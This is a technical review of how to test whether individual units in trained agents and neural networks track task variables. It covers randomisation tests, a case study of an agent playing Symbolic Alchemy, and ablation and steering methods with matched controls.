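For the two-armed agent, the hidden state is the better series to shift. It follows the same rule throughout, whereas the belief starts at 0.5 in every episode and a unit's activation may depend on how full the memory is. But a unit that tracks the belief lags behind each flip of the state, so its correlation with the state may peak a few trials away from zero shift. With N = 19, such a unit would fail the test however well it tracked the belief. With a larger N, a unit whose correlation peaks near zero shift can still pass.

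**Phase randomisation** treats a series as a sum of waves, keeps the size of each wave and randomises its phase, or timing. The result drifts as slowly as the original but has no connection with the task. Its distribution is bell-shaped, which is wrong for spike counts, so Shin and colleagues also used a version that replaces the values with normally distributed ones in the same rank order, randomises the phases, and then puts the original values back in the new rank order.

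Many agent units fit neither version well. An LSTM unit may jump when the evidence changes, stay at its limit for many steps and reset between episodes, but phase randomisation turns these patterns into smooth fluctuations. Tests based on artificial noise can also mislead when the series have trends. *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) notes that two unrelated series can pass a test against slowly drifting noise if each is a simple trend.

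**Conditional randomisation.** Some tasks choose what to present partly on the basis of the subject's earlier behaviour, so the analyst can't redraw the sequence freely. Harris and Miller (2023), in *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series*, redraw each event from its probability given the recorded choices and rewards. In their example, a stimulus appears on the left with probability 0.8 during a "left block". A choice that matches its side earns a reward with probability 0.8, and any other choice does so with probability 0.2. If the subject chose left and won, the stimulus was on the left with probability

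(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94

If the subject chose left and lost, the two sides are equally likely. The analyst redraws every stimulus with these probabilities and recalculates the score.

Harris and Miller simulated one subject that could see the stimulus and one that could not but learned from rewards. The test detected sight in 948 of 1,000 sessions for the first subject and 41 of 1,000 for the second. When the score compared each stimulus with the next choice, redrawing stimuli from past events alone gave 303 false positives in 1,000, compared with 40 for the full method, because the redrawn stimuli no longer fitted the rewards that had influenced that choice. The full method can't be used if rewards are deterministic, because the choice and reward then determine the stimulus and every redraw is identical to the original.

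In the two-armed task, this method can also detect a misaligned log or a leaked state. If the analyst redraws the hidden state to fit all the choices and rewards, no unit should match the true state better than it matches the redrawn states.

### A benchmark with known answers

Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026), in *INTENSE*, measured how much these precautions matter in simulations where the correct answers are known. INTENSE is a software tool that uses mutual information to screen neurons against many behavioural variables. Each simulated experiment contained 500 artificial neural signals and 20 behavioural variables. Each signal was linked to exactly one variable, so only 5% of the signal-variable pairs were real.

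With tests that treated time points as independent, only 6–13% of the detected pairs were real on average, even though the threshold was p < 0.001. Among pairs picked at random, 5% would have been real. INTENSE instead compares each score with the scores after circular shifts, which move the variable in time and wrap its end around to the beginning. With strong and reliable signals, 99% of its detections were real for continuous variables and 92% for discrete ones. These signals imitate calcium imaging, in which fluorescence fades over a second or two, so the figures for an agent's units would differ.

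Pospelov and colleagues also checked the tool on real recordings by pairing one mouse's neurons with another mouse's behaviour. With the delay between them fixed at zero, 1.8 of every 1,000 pairs passed p < 0.001. When the tool searched for the best delay within two seconds either way, the rate rose to 6.4 per 1,000, because the null scores did not include the same search. Trying several alignments between activations and rewards and reporting the best one leads to the same error, unless the whole search is repeated on every set of null data.

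INTENSE reduced the rate to 0.6 per 1,000 by setting a minimum effect size: each pair had to carry at least 0.04 bits more information than the average shifted pair. For normally distributed variables, 0.04 bits corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23.

### Testing the units of an agent

With an artificial agent, the analyst can run thousands of episodes and control how the hidden state changes, which avoids many of the difficulties that neuroscientists face. The simplest sound approach is to treat each episode as one sample. For each unit, the analyst calculates the correlation between activation and the variable of interest within each episode, then averages these correlations. To build the null distribution, the analyst repeatedly pairs each episode's activations with the variable from a different episode, chosen at random, and recalculates the average. If 1,000 random pairings produce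 k averages at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/1,001. If the agent's memory carries over between episodes, each sample should be the whole stretch between memory resets.

For the hidden state of the two-armed task, the analyst can also draw fresh sequences from the environment's code, because the state flips regardless of what the agent does. The analyst needs complete new episodes for the belief, which depends on the agent's choices and rewards, and for any state the agent controls, such as its position in a maze. The timing of the flips should vary between episodes. If the state flipped on trial 50 in every episode, all the swapped sequences would match the original and no unit could pass the test.

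A significant result shows only that the unit and the variable are related by more than chance. A unit that only copies the last choice would pass the test, so the analyst still needs the regressions and matched comparisons described earlier, or Harris's version of the swap with the choice and reward as confounding variables.

Testing 256 units against state, reward and action requires 768 tests. If no unit were related to any of these variables, about 38 results would be significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.000065. A test based on random pairings would need more than 15,000 of them to reach a p-value that low.

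A more efficient method compares each unit's correlations with the largest ones that arise by chance. For each random pairing of episodes, the analyst scores all the units on all three variables and keeps only the highest absolute correlation. A correlation from the original pairing counts as significant if its absolute value exceeds 95% of these maxima. A thousand random pairings are usually enough. The method accounts for similarity between units because it scores the whole layer under each pairing.

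Similar units also make the number of significant units hard to interpret. If many units drift together, an average of 38 false positives could come from a few in most experiments and hundreds in an occasional one. Shin and colleagues used a binomial test on the count for their neurons, but that test assumes the units are independent. It is safer to count how many units pass in each random pairing and compare the real count with those counts.

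Pospelov and colleagues used a strict, fixed threshold and did not correct for the number of neurons, because with a correction the same neuron could pass in a small recording and fail in a large one. They also relied on a minimum effect size and the measured false-positive rate. This is reasonable for a survey of many units, where a known share of errors is acceptable, but a claim about one particular unit needs the correction.

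With enough data, almost any unit in a trained network will show a statistically significant relation to almost any variable, because there is no spiking noise to hide weak effects. Over 10,000 independent trials, a correlation of 0.03 gives a t-value of 3 but explains less than 0.1% of the unit's variance. Analysts should therefore report the correlation or another measure of effect size alongside the p-value.

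The highest score in a layer will also overstate that unit's selectivity. If 10,000 trials carry as much information as 410 independent ones, the strongest of 256 independent units that are unrelated to the variable will typically have a correlation with it of about 0.15 or −0.15. Choosing the unit on half of the episodes and measuring its score on the other half removes this bias.

A randomisation test can't show that training produced a unit's selectivity, because untrained networks can also carry information about beliefs and recent inputs. An easy check is to feed the trained agent's recorded observations, choices and rewards into copies of the network with random weights, then score their units in the same way. Replaying the trained agent's history matters because an untrained agent would make different choices, and those choices would correlate differently with the state.

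In the two-armed task, an untrained unit that passed on the agent's latest choice would correlate with the hidden state at up to 0.70. A trained unit with a correlation of 0.60 would therefore be unremarkable, however small its p-value. A comparison of trained and untrained networks should use the same number of units from each, since the best of 256 will tend to score higher than the best of 48. It should also include the score after controlling for choice and reward, which lowers the correlation an untrained network can reach without learning.

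**Training seeds.** Thousands of episodes from one network give precise evidence about that network, but they can't show whether another training run would produce a similar unit. For a claim about what agents learn, each trained network is one observation. Because unit numbers don't correspond between networks, the analyst compares summaries such as the best held-out score or the share of units above a fixed effect size. If training made no difference, the chance of the trained network scoring higher than its untrained copy in every run would be 1 in 32 for five runs and 1 in 1,024 for ten. Runs in which no similar unit appears belong in the report too, especially if those agents earn as much reward as the others.

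## LSTM and transformer units in an agent that plays Symbolic Alchemy

AlKhamissi and colleagues trained an agent that combines an LSTM with a transformer to play Symbolic Alchemy. The analyst knows the game's hidden rules exactly, so the study is a good case for the checks described so far.

### The game

Wang, King and colleagues (2021) designed the game Alchemy as a test of meta-reinforcement learning. The player dips stones into potions to raise the stones' value, then drops them into a cauldron to collect their points. In the symbolic version, the player receives a list of numbers instead of a picture. An episode has ten trials, each with three new stones and twelve new potions.

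A stone has a colour, a size and a shape, and it displays the number of points it would currently earn. It also has a hidden position on one of the eight corners of a cube, with coordinates c₁, c₂ and c₃ that are each −1 or +1. The corner sets the points:

points = 15 if c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 3, and c₁ + c₂ + c₃ otherwise

One corner is therefore worth +15, three are worth +1, three −1 and one −3.

Each potion colour pushes one coordinate in one direction. The six colours form three pairs with opposite effects: red and green, yellow and orange, and pink and turquoise. If turquoise raises a coordinate from −1 to +1, pink lowers it again. From the corner (−1, +1, +1), which is worth +1, one colour leads to the +15 corner, two lead to corners worth −1, and three have no effect. In some episodes, the cube is missing edges, so a stone may have to lose points before it can reach the best corner.

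An episode's "chemistry" consists of what each potion colour does, which stone appearance belongs to which corner, and which edges are missing. There are 167,424 possible chemistries, and the player has to work out the current one by experiment. The colours are paired the same way in every episode, so a player that knows the pairs can learn about two colours from one potion.

### The agent and its score

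The agent receives 21 numbers at each step. Fifteen describe the features and points of the three stones and whether each stone is already in the cauldron. The other six give the number of potions left of each colour. The agent can put any stone into any colour of potion or into the cauldron, or do nothing, which makes 22 actions.

After each potion, the agent stores the stone's features before and after, the potion's colour and the reward. The transformer compares these memories with the current state and produces the 64 pooled numbers described earlier. These numbers go into an LSTM with 256 units, along with an encoded version of the current state and the previous action and reward. One linear layer turns the LSTM's output into the policy, and another turns it into a value estimate.

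The agent scored 272.85 on average over 1,000 held-out episodes. An ideal observer that chose its own moves scored 284.42, and a program that uses potions at random until a stone reaches 15 points scored 146.07. The agent's score was therefore about 92% of the way from the program's score to the ideal observer's.

This score depends on a simplified version of the game's controls. In the original version, each action refers to one of the twelve individual potions, whose colours change from trial to trial, and the agent scored only about 156. The simplified controls therefore gave the agent the potions' colours directly, though it still had to learn which colours were opposites. AlKhamissi and colleagues also added small penalties for wasted moves during training, and without them the score was 236.06.

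### The reported units

At each step of the 1,000 episodes, AlKhamissi and colleagues recorded which stone the agent chose, that stone's corner and appearance, and the activation of every unit. They then averaged each unit's activation over all steps with the same corner, appearance or action. The table lists the seven units they describe individually.

| Network | Unit | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
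| LSTM | 192 | Active only when the chosen stone is stone 3 and it is in the +15 corner |
| LSTM | 84 | Proportional to the chosen stone's points, whichever stone it is |
| LSTM | 26 | More positive when the chosen stone has negative points |
| Transformer | 34 | Positive when the agent chooses turquoise, negative for pink |
| Transformer | 56 | The reverse of unit 34 |
| Transformer | 60 | Positive when the agent chooses yellow, negative for orange |
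| Transformer | 9 | Active when the agent chooses stone 1, whatever the potion |

The paper reports that 10 of the 64 transformer units (15.6%) had a positive activation for one colour and a negative activation for its opposite, while no LSTM unit did. LSTM units mostly tracked combinations of stone and points. No unit tracked a single visual feature or a whole appearance, and none tracked a corner except through its points.

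These results all come from one trained agent, whereas Wang and colleagues trained five to eight copies of their agent in each condition. AlKhamissi and colleagues report no significance test for the units and did not intervene on any of them.

### Corner, points or action

The agent receives each stone's points as input, so a unit that tracks them may only be copying that input. Unit 192 could be copying the points of stone 3 and responding only when they are high. Unit 84 can't be copying a single stone's points, because it tracks the points of whichever stone the agent chose, but a unit that added up the points of all three stones would show a similar pattern.

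AlKhamissi and colleagues also plotted unit 192 against the stone's appearance and found no dependence. They interpret this as the unit responding to the stone's state regardless of its features. A copied input would give the same flat curve, because the match between appearances and corners varies randomly between episodes, and each appearance is worth 15 points in some episodes and −3 in others.

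Only one corner of the cube is worth +15 and only one is worth −3, so recordings from ordinary play cannot show whether a unit that responds to one of these corners tracks the corner itself or its point value. A unit that tracks position on the cube could be identified only if its activation differs among the three +1 corners or among the three −1 corners.

Unit 192 may also track an action. It makes sense to put a stone worth 15 points in the cauldron, so "the agent chose stone 3 and it was worth 15" is nearly the same condition as "the agent put stone 3 in the cauldron". The LSTM's output feeds directly into the policy, so some units should covary with the upcoming action, as in the 48-unit agent of Wang and Kurth-Nelson. Units 84 and 26 are ambiguous in the same way, because the agent almost never deposits stones with negative points.

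Two tests could distinguish these possibilities. The analyst could log all three stones at every step and look at steps where stone 3 is worth 15 but the agent acts on another stone. If unit 192 is still active, it follows the stone rather than the action. The analyst could also take a step from late in an episode, when appearance alone reveals the corner, and rerun it with the points entry changed from +15 to +1. The unit's activation would change if it copies that entry, but not if it is computed from the stone's features.

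AlKhamissi and colleagues found no unit that tracks a corner separately from its point value, so they conjecture that the network reduces the cube to a square with one vertex for each of the four values. The agent's behaviour makes this doubtful. A stone worth +1 can be in any of three corners, and each needs a different potion colour to reach +15. An agent that knew only the point values would waste many potions, yet this one scored 309.90 in episodes without missing edges, against 313.31 for the ideal observer. The network probably distinguishes the three corners through several units together, or by combining the stone's features with stored experiences. A linear probe trained on the whole LSTM layer to distinguish the +1 corners would test this directly.

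### Potion pairs

The ten transformer units are the study's most interesting finding, but the count is hard to interpret without the exact criterion. If each unit's average activation for each colour were equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of opposite signs in at least one of the three pairs would be 1 − (½)³ = 7/8, or 56 of 64 units. If the criterion required opposite signs in all three pairs, 8 units would be expected to meet it by chance, and ten or more would do so about 27% of the time. The examples each involve one pair, so AlKhamissi and colleagues probably required the activations to reach some size, but they don't give a threshold.

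Like the selectivity index, the criterion depends on where zero lies, so a unit that averages 0.4 for turquoise and 0.1 for pink doesn't meet it. If the LSTM units have larger constant offsets than the transformer units, that could explain part of the difference between the two networks. Subtracting each unit's average over the six colours would remove the offsets.

A simple test would need only the activations that AlKhamissi and colleagues already recorded. Six colours can form three pairs in 5 × 3 × 1 = 15 ways, only one of which is true. The analyst would fix a threshold in advance, count the units that meet the criterion under each pairing, and compare the true pairing's count with the other 14. The table uses three idealised units to show why this comparison is informative, counting any opposite signs within a pair.

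| Average activation | Pairings under which the unit counts |
|---|---|
| +0.5 for turquoise, −0.5 for pink, 0 for the rest | 3, including the true one |
| +0.5 for turquoise, −0.1 for each of the rest | All 15 |
| +0.5 for turquoise, −0.5 for red, 0 for the rest | 3, not including the true one |

The unit in the middle row meets the criterion for a potion-pair unit even though it responds only to turquoise. A unit that tracked the number of turquoise potions left could behave this way, because the agent can choose turquoise only when some remain. Ten such units would give a count of ten under every pairing, so the test would correctly show no difference between the true pairing and the others.

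With one network, the test can't reach the usual 5% significance level, because even if the true pairing has the highest count, the p-value is 1/15, or about 0.067. The probability of it ranking first by chance in two independently trained networks is 1/225, or about 0.004. AlKhamissi and colleagues ran all their experiments on a machine with a single graphics processor, so training more copies should be feasible. Six of the 14 false pairings share one pair with the true one, so a real effect would raise their counts too. The other eight share none, which makes them a better baseline for judging the size of the effect.

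Even a clear result would not show that the network has learned that the colours are opposites. Suppose a unit stores how well turquoise has worked so far in the episode and uses no information about pink. The agent will choose turquoise mostly in episodes where turquoise helps and the unit is positive. It will choose pink mostly in episodes where pink helps. Turquoise does harm in those episodes, so the unit is negative. The unit would therefore pass the test, but the opposite signs would come from the game's rules and the agent's choices.

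Such a unit would track part of the hidden chemistry, which is arguably a more important finding than a fixed code for colour. The analyst could test for this by regressing the activation on both the chosen colour and the ideal observer's belief about what turquoise does. To test whether the unit reflects a learned link between pink and turquoise, the analyst could use only steps at which the agent has tried pink but not turquoise in the current episode. The agent has not yet seen what turquoise does at those steps, so any response to what pink did would have to come from that link.

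### Whether the agent uses the pairs

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested whether the agent's behaviour showed knowledge of the pairs. If orange has turned a small stone into a large one, a player that knows the pairs can infer that yellow makes stones smaller, and should never put a small stone into it. They counted how often the agent made this kind of mistake with a colour whose effect it had not yet seen. The ideal observer made none. The agent made many, though fewer than the random program, so any knowledge of the pairs in its units had only a limited effect on its choices.

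The comparison with random play may also overstate what the agent has learned. The test counts total mistakes rather than mistakes per opportunity, and an agent that mostly repeats colours already found to be useful will try fewer unknown ones. It could therefore make fewer mistakes without having learned anything about pairs.

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by writing two artificial players, identical except that only one knew the pairs, and measuring which better predicted an agent's actions. The player without this knowledge better predicted the actions of their main agent, a larger transformer that scored 155.4 on the symbolic game. When they gave the agent the ideal observer's belief as an extra input, the player that knew the pairs became the better predictor. The same comparison for AlKhamissi and colleagues' agent would show whether knowledge of the pairs affects its choices.

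The agent's score depends on the transformer's output as a whole. It fell from 272.85 to 168.88 when AlKhamissi and colleagues stopped the trained agent from storing memories. This intervention removes everything the transformer could learn from the episode, so the drop doesn't measure what the ten units contribute.

### The comparison with the brain

AlKhamissi and colleagues designed the agent's LSTM as a model of the prefrontal cortex and its transformer, with its stored experiences, as a model of the hippocampus. They link the different roles of the LSTM and transformer units to a similar division of labour in the brain. *The Emergence of Abstract and Episodic Neurons in Episodic Meta-RL* (AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and Spranger, 2021) had earlier reported two classes of unit in a related agent.

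*Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Samborska, Butler and colleagues, 2022) reports recordings of neurons in mice that solved a series of problems with the same structure but different physical layouts. Prefrontal neurons responded similarly across problems, while hippocampal responses depended more on the details of each problem.

The Alchemy results match this only in part. LSTM units that track a stone's points regardless of its appearance resemble prefrontal neurons that ignore physical details. But the potion pairs are a rule shared by every episode, and the units reported to reflect them are in the transformer, which represents the hippocampus. The mouse results suggest that a shared rule would appear in the LSTM. If the transformer units instead track what the turquoise potion does in the current episode, the match would be better, but those units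 would no longer be evidence of an abstract rule.

The agent's architecture offers a simpler explanation for the difference. Every stored memory includes a potion colour, so colour is prominent in the transformer's input. The LSTM receives the stones' points and has to supply the policy and the value estimate, so we would expect some of its units to be related to points.

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, made a more detailed comparison between a transformer and the hippocampus. Their network learned to find rewards in new grids and branching mazes from a record of earlier exploration. They trained five copies and analysed the activity of whole layers in the best one, rather than searching for selective units. The network developed similar representations of environments that had the same structure but different sensory input, which they relate to the hippocampus and the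 neighbouring entorhinal cortex. A transformer used as a model of the hippocampus can therefore represent shared structure too, which makes the division proposed for the Alchemy agent look less clear-cut.

### Later work with Alchemy

Later studies have improved play or examined learning, but have not tested these unit findings. In *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2023) trained a transformer to predict the game's next observation and reward, then used it to search through possible moves. Their system scored 251.5, against 155.4 for Wang and colleagues' agent. The transformer would be a useful second network to examine for potion-pair units, because it was trained only to predict, using data from random play. Any such units could not be a by-product of the agent preferring helpful colours during training, although the analyst would still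 have to separate the effects of colour from those of belief.

*Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (Sawyer, Ke and colleagues, 2024) measured the behaviour, but not the internal activations, of language models playing a text version of Symbolic Alchemy. Without extra help, no model improved significantly over the ten trials of an episode, but several did when asked after each trial to summarise what they had seen.

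In the most relevant follow-up, *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025) trained a small transformer to predict which stone a potion would produce, given examples from the same chemistry. In one experiment, they left out every example of one potion pair, so the network had to infer the pair's effect from the rest of the cube. In the runs they analysed, it learned to do this for chemistries it had never seen.

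The network first learned to choose among the eight stones in the current chemistry. It then learned to use the points to find the query stone's neighbours on the cube, and only later to pick the right neighbour. When Saha and colleagues removed all the points from the trained network's input, its accuracy fell below 10%. When they removed only the query stone's points, accuracy stayed above 40%.

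The network therefore relied heavily on points, but it had learned more than a square of four values, because it could tell apart the neighbours of the +15 stone, which are all worth +1. Unlike AlKhamissi and colleagues' agent, it was trained directly on the identity of each stone, so the two networks may represent the cube differently. Saha and colleagues did not look for the units or circuits behind this ability.

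## Testing whether behaviour depends on the unit

To test whether a unit affects an agent's behaviour, the analyst changes the unit's activation while the network runs and compares behaviour with and without the change. Ablation replaces the activation with an uninformative value, and steering sets it to a value that should produce a particular behaviour.

| Intervention | New activation | What it removes | How it can create an unnatural state |
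|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | The unit's usual level and its variation | The unit may never normally be near 0 |
| Mean ablation | Its average over many steps | Its variation | The average may fall between the values the unit takes |
| Resampled ablation | Its value at another step | Its link with the current situation | The unit may contradict the rest of the network |
| Memory clearing | What the current input alone adds | What it kept from earlier steps | Memory is normally empty only at the start of an episode |
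| Steering | A value the analyst chooses | Its own signal, in favour of the chosen one | The value may lie outside the unit's range |

### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

An activation can be split into a usual level, μ, and a part that varies with the situation, δ. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which tested attention components in language models, uses this split to explain why zero and mean ablation can disagree. Zero ablation removes both parts, whereas mean ablation removes only δ.

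Suppose the two-armed agent's choice depends on two units. Unit A is 0.8 when the belief favours arm +1 and 0.4 when it favours arm −1. Unit B is always 0.6. The agent chooses arm +1 with probability σ(5A + 5B − 6).

| Intervention | Chooses +1 when belief favours +1 | Chooses +1 when belief favours −1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 27% |
| A set to zero | 5% | 5% |
| A set to its mean, or resampled | 50% | 50% |
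| B set to zero | 12% | 2% |
| B set to its mean, or resampled | 73% | 27% |

The intact agent follows its belief on 73% of trials. This falls to 50% when the analyst sets A to zero and to 55% when the analyst sets B to zero. B carries no information, but zeroing makes it look almost as important as A because the later calculation relies on B being 0.6. Mean or resampled ablation reveals this.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found the same pattern in a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, answering questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected MLP neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. The effect carried over to reworded and new questions. But replacing the 12 activations with their values from other questions changed almost nothing. The neurons typically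 had activations of about 2.5, which varied by only about 0.1 between questions, so they behaved like unit B. A large loss under zero ablation, even with a random control, therefore doesn't show that a unit carries a particular variable.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for many units, but it isn't always the most disruptive choice. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units in an image classifier to their means did more damage than setting them to zero. Those units could not be negative and may have been at exactly zero for many images, which would make zero a more natural value than the mean. In networks that score language models' answers, *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports more variable results from mean ablation than from zero ablation. Optimal ablation instead sets units to the constant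 that does the least damage to performance.

Resampling replaces a unit's activation with a value the unit takes at another step, but the combination with other units' activations may still be new. If the replacement value comes from a trial with the opposite belief, the network receives conflicting signals. The source step also determines what is being tested. A value from a random step disrupts the unit's relationship to belief, choice and reward all at once. To test belief alone, the analyst can use a value from a step with the same last choice and reward but a different belief.

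An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so if an ablation lasts a whole episode, a small early change can lead to a very different history. The analyst can measure the immediate effect by replaying recorded episodes and comparing the policy probabilities at each step with and without the ablation, then let the agent play freely to measure the effect on reward.

### Clearing only a unit's memory

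The analyst clears an LSTM unit's memory by setting its carried-over term, fₜ · cₜ₋₁, to zero and running the rest of the step as usual. A unit that copies the last reward should then change little, but one that adds up evidence should lose everything except the latest outcome.

In the five-trial example from the introduction, two early wins kept the belief that s = +1 at 0.73 after the loss on trial 3, so a good agent would try arm +1 again. An agent that remembered only the loss would have a belief of 0.21 and switch. If clearing one unit's memory makes the agent switch after a single loss, the agent probably relies on that unit to store information about the earlier wins.

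The old information can return through the previous output hₜ₋₁, which feeds into every unit's gates. A stricter test also removes the unit's entry from hₜ₋₁ when computing the gates. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses a related intervention on a network that has to stop at the right place on a track. It sets one neuron's recurrent output to zero throughout a trial but leaves the neuron's connection to the output layer intact, then measures how far the most likely stopping point moves. This separates the neuron's influence through the rest of the network from its direct influence on the output.

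One useful check is to clear the unit at the first step of an episode, when its memory is already empty and nothing should change. Another is to clear other units with similarly open forget gates, since emptying any long-lasting memory mid-episode might disrupt the agent's behaviour.

### Steering to a chosen value

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put ablation and steering on one scale. They take two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a true and a false version of a statement. If the unit's activation is a on the current input and a′ on its partner, and m is the midpoint between them, then setting the unit to v gives a dose of

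λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the partner's value. For unit A in a trial where the belief favours arm +1, setting the activation to zero is a dose of 2 × 0.6 / (−0.4) = −3. Zero ablation therefore steers the agent towards arm −1 at three times the unit's normal signal strength, which is why the agent chose arm +1 only 5% of the time.

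Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, replacing one MLP neuron's value with its value from the opposite statement removed 53% of the model's preference for the correct verdict. In each of the other three models, two neurons together accounted for 54% to 57%. However, the verdict is also the model's next word, so these neurons may track the word the model is about to produce rather than whether the statement is true.

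Steering is more convincing when it moves behaviour towards a predicted outcome and not just away from the usual one. With two actions, the difference is easy to miss because any damage that makes the agent choose at random will raise its use of the worse arm to 50%. The analyst should therefore check that steering can raise use of the worse arm above 50%, and that setting the unit to its level for s = +1 favours arm +1 whatever the agent believed beforehand.

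In a second experiment, Yavuz gave three language models questions with a hidden intermediate step, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar and the intermediate step is Simba. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 selected neurons from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step. The models then preferred the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, whereas copying the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect. The median score of the intermediate answer rose by 4.1 and that of the correct answer fell by 3.7. But copying activations from an unrelated multi-step question also removed most of the preference for the correct answer, so part of the effect was general disruption.

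Large doses can also activate parts of a network that are inactive in natural conditions, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls "hidden pathways". If unit A normally stays between 0.4 and 0.8, a later unit that responds only when A exceeds 1.2 is normally inactive. Setting A to 2 would activate it and could change the choice through a route the agent never uses. Testing several values within the normal range, and checking that the response grows steadily, makes this less likely. In the study by Ahmad and colleagues, the responses of later units were close to linear between doses of −1 and 1 but levelled off below −1.

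### Matched controls

The basic control is to repeat the intervention on an equal number of random units from the same layer with similar activation sizes. Many random draws are better than one because they show how much the damage varies. Yavuz drew only one random group per question.

Matching the size of the change matters because some parts of a network are sensitive to any disturbance. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this on whole blocks of image classifiers. They measured the change that mean ablation of a block made to the residual stream, then applied that change with its entries shuffled, which kept its size but destroyed its meaning. In the smallest MambaVision model, the real and shuffled changes reduced accuracy by almost the same amount on average. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, the real change reduced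 accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than the shuffled one. An analyst can apply the same method to a single MLP neuron by shuffling the vector it adds to the residual stream.

The other control is a behaviour that the intervention should not change. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) gives an example from a transformer that fills in number puzzles. On boards where two cells each had only one possible digit, mean ablation of the neurons linked to one cell lowered the probability of its correct digit by 0.59. The score for the other cell's digit barely changed, whereas general damage to the network would have affected both cells.

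*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) did this on a larger scale, with 46 tasks and six language models. For each task, the researchers selected the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect and replaced their activations with values from an altered version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain, such as language or physical reasoning, but by only 2.5% in other domains. Zero and mean ablation gave similar results. This specificity is strong evidence about groups of neurons, but it doesn't identify what any one neuron tracks.

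### How redundancy hides a unit

A unit can influence every choice and still appear unimportant when the analyst removes it alone. Suppose two units encode the same belief, and each adds 2 to the log-odds of choosing the better arm. The agent chooses that arm with probability σ(4), or 98%. Removing one unit lowers this to 88%, and removing both lowers it to 50%. If the agent always takes its most probable action, removing either unit alone changes no choices. Analysts should therefore measure changes in the policy's log-odds as well as in actions and reward.

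Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons and found many alternative subsets that could change a model's preferred answer. Among cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. This was more common when the model's initial preference was weak.

Other components can also compensate for an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues found units downstream of the truth neurons that normally push against the verdict. Weakening the truth neurons' signal also weakened this opposition, so the model's answer changed less than it otherwise would have. The opposing units did not switch on in response to the damage.

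Removing several units together can reveal effects that removing them one at a time misses. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searched for known backup components in the language model GPT-2 small by measuring the effect of removing each one after others were already gone. This ranked backups above other components with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.97, compared with 0.60 to 0.75 for removing components one at a time. Kousar and Zia found that removing all blocks of one type together did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals. In an agent, the analyst can start by removing a unit together with the units whose activations correlate most strongly with its own.

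### The dispute over selective units

Researchers have argued since 2018 about whether selective units matter more than others. Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time in image classifiers and compared each unit's selectivity index with the resulting increase in test loss. The rank correlation was 0.095 in a network that recognised handwritten digits. It was −0.428 in networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, so more selective units tended to matter less there, mainly in early layers. Using mutual information instead of the index gave similar results.

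This design measures average loss over all classes, which can hide damage to one of them. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) measured accuracy for each class separately. In a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%. Accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms, but a 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

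The largest of 365 losses will usually be positive even if a unit has no special role. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared removing single units with removing random directions, which mix all the units in a layer, and found that removing single units caused larger losses in particular classes. They also used a unit's selectivity for each class to predict which class would have the largest loss. The predictions were right 38% of the time in networks not used to fit them, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. Selective units therefore often matter for specific classes, but selectivity often fails to predict which class will have the largest loss. Zhou and colleagues agreed that selectivity poorly predicts overall loss, so the two studies are compatible.

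Neither study could show whether a network has to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, point out that single-unit ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to work with it. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, they changed the training instead:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity index

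A negative α penalises selectivity. In one network, this lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In another, it reduced selectivity by a factor of about 20 and accuracy by 2 points. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested.

The selectivity might have moved from single units to combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted sum of units with the highest selectivity, and found that its selectivity had also fallen. Networks can evidently classify images well with much less selectivity than they normally develop. But this doesn't show what selective units do in an ordinary network, which may still rely on them.

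Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tested when selectivity matters during training in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. In early and middle layers of a 50-layer classifier, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images) and fell over the next few. Penalising selectivity from the start reduced final accuracy, but the same penalty had little effect if it began after the first epoch. Selective units in those layers may therefore be left over from early training, though a strong penalty on an untrained network could also disrupt learning in other ways.

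In the trained network, removing the most selective units did less damage than removing random units in some earlier layers, but more damage in the last layers. The same pattern could appear in an agent, since layers close to the policy naturally separate the actions.

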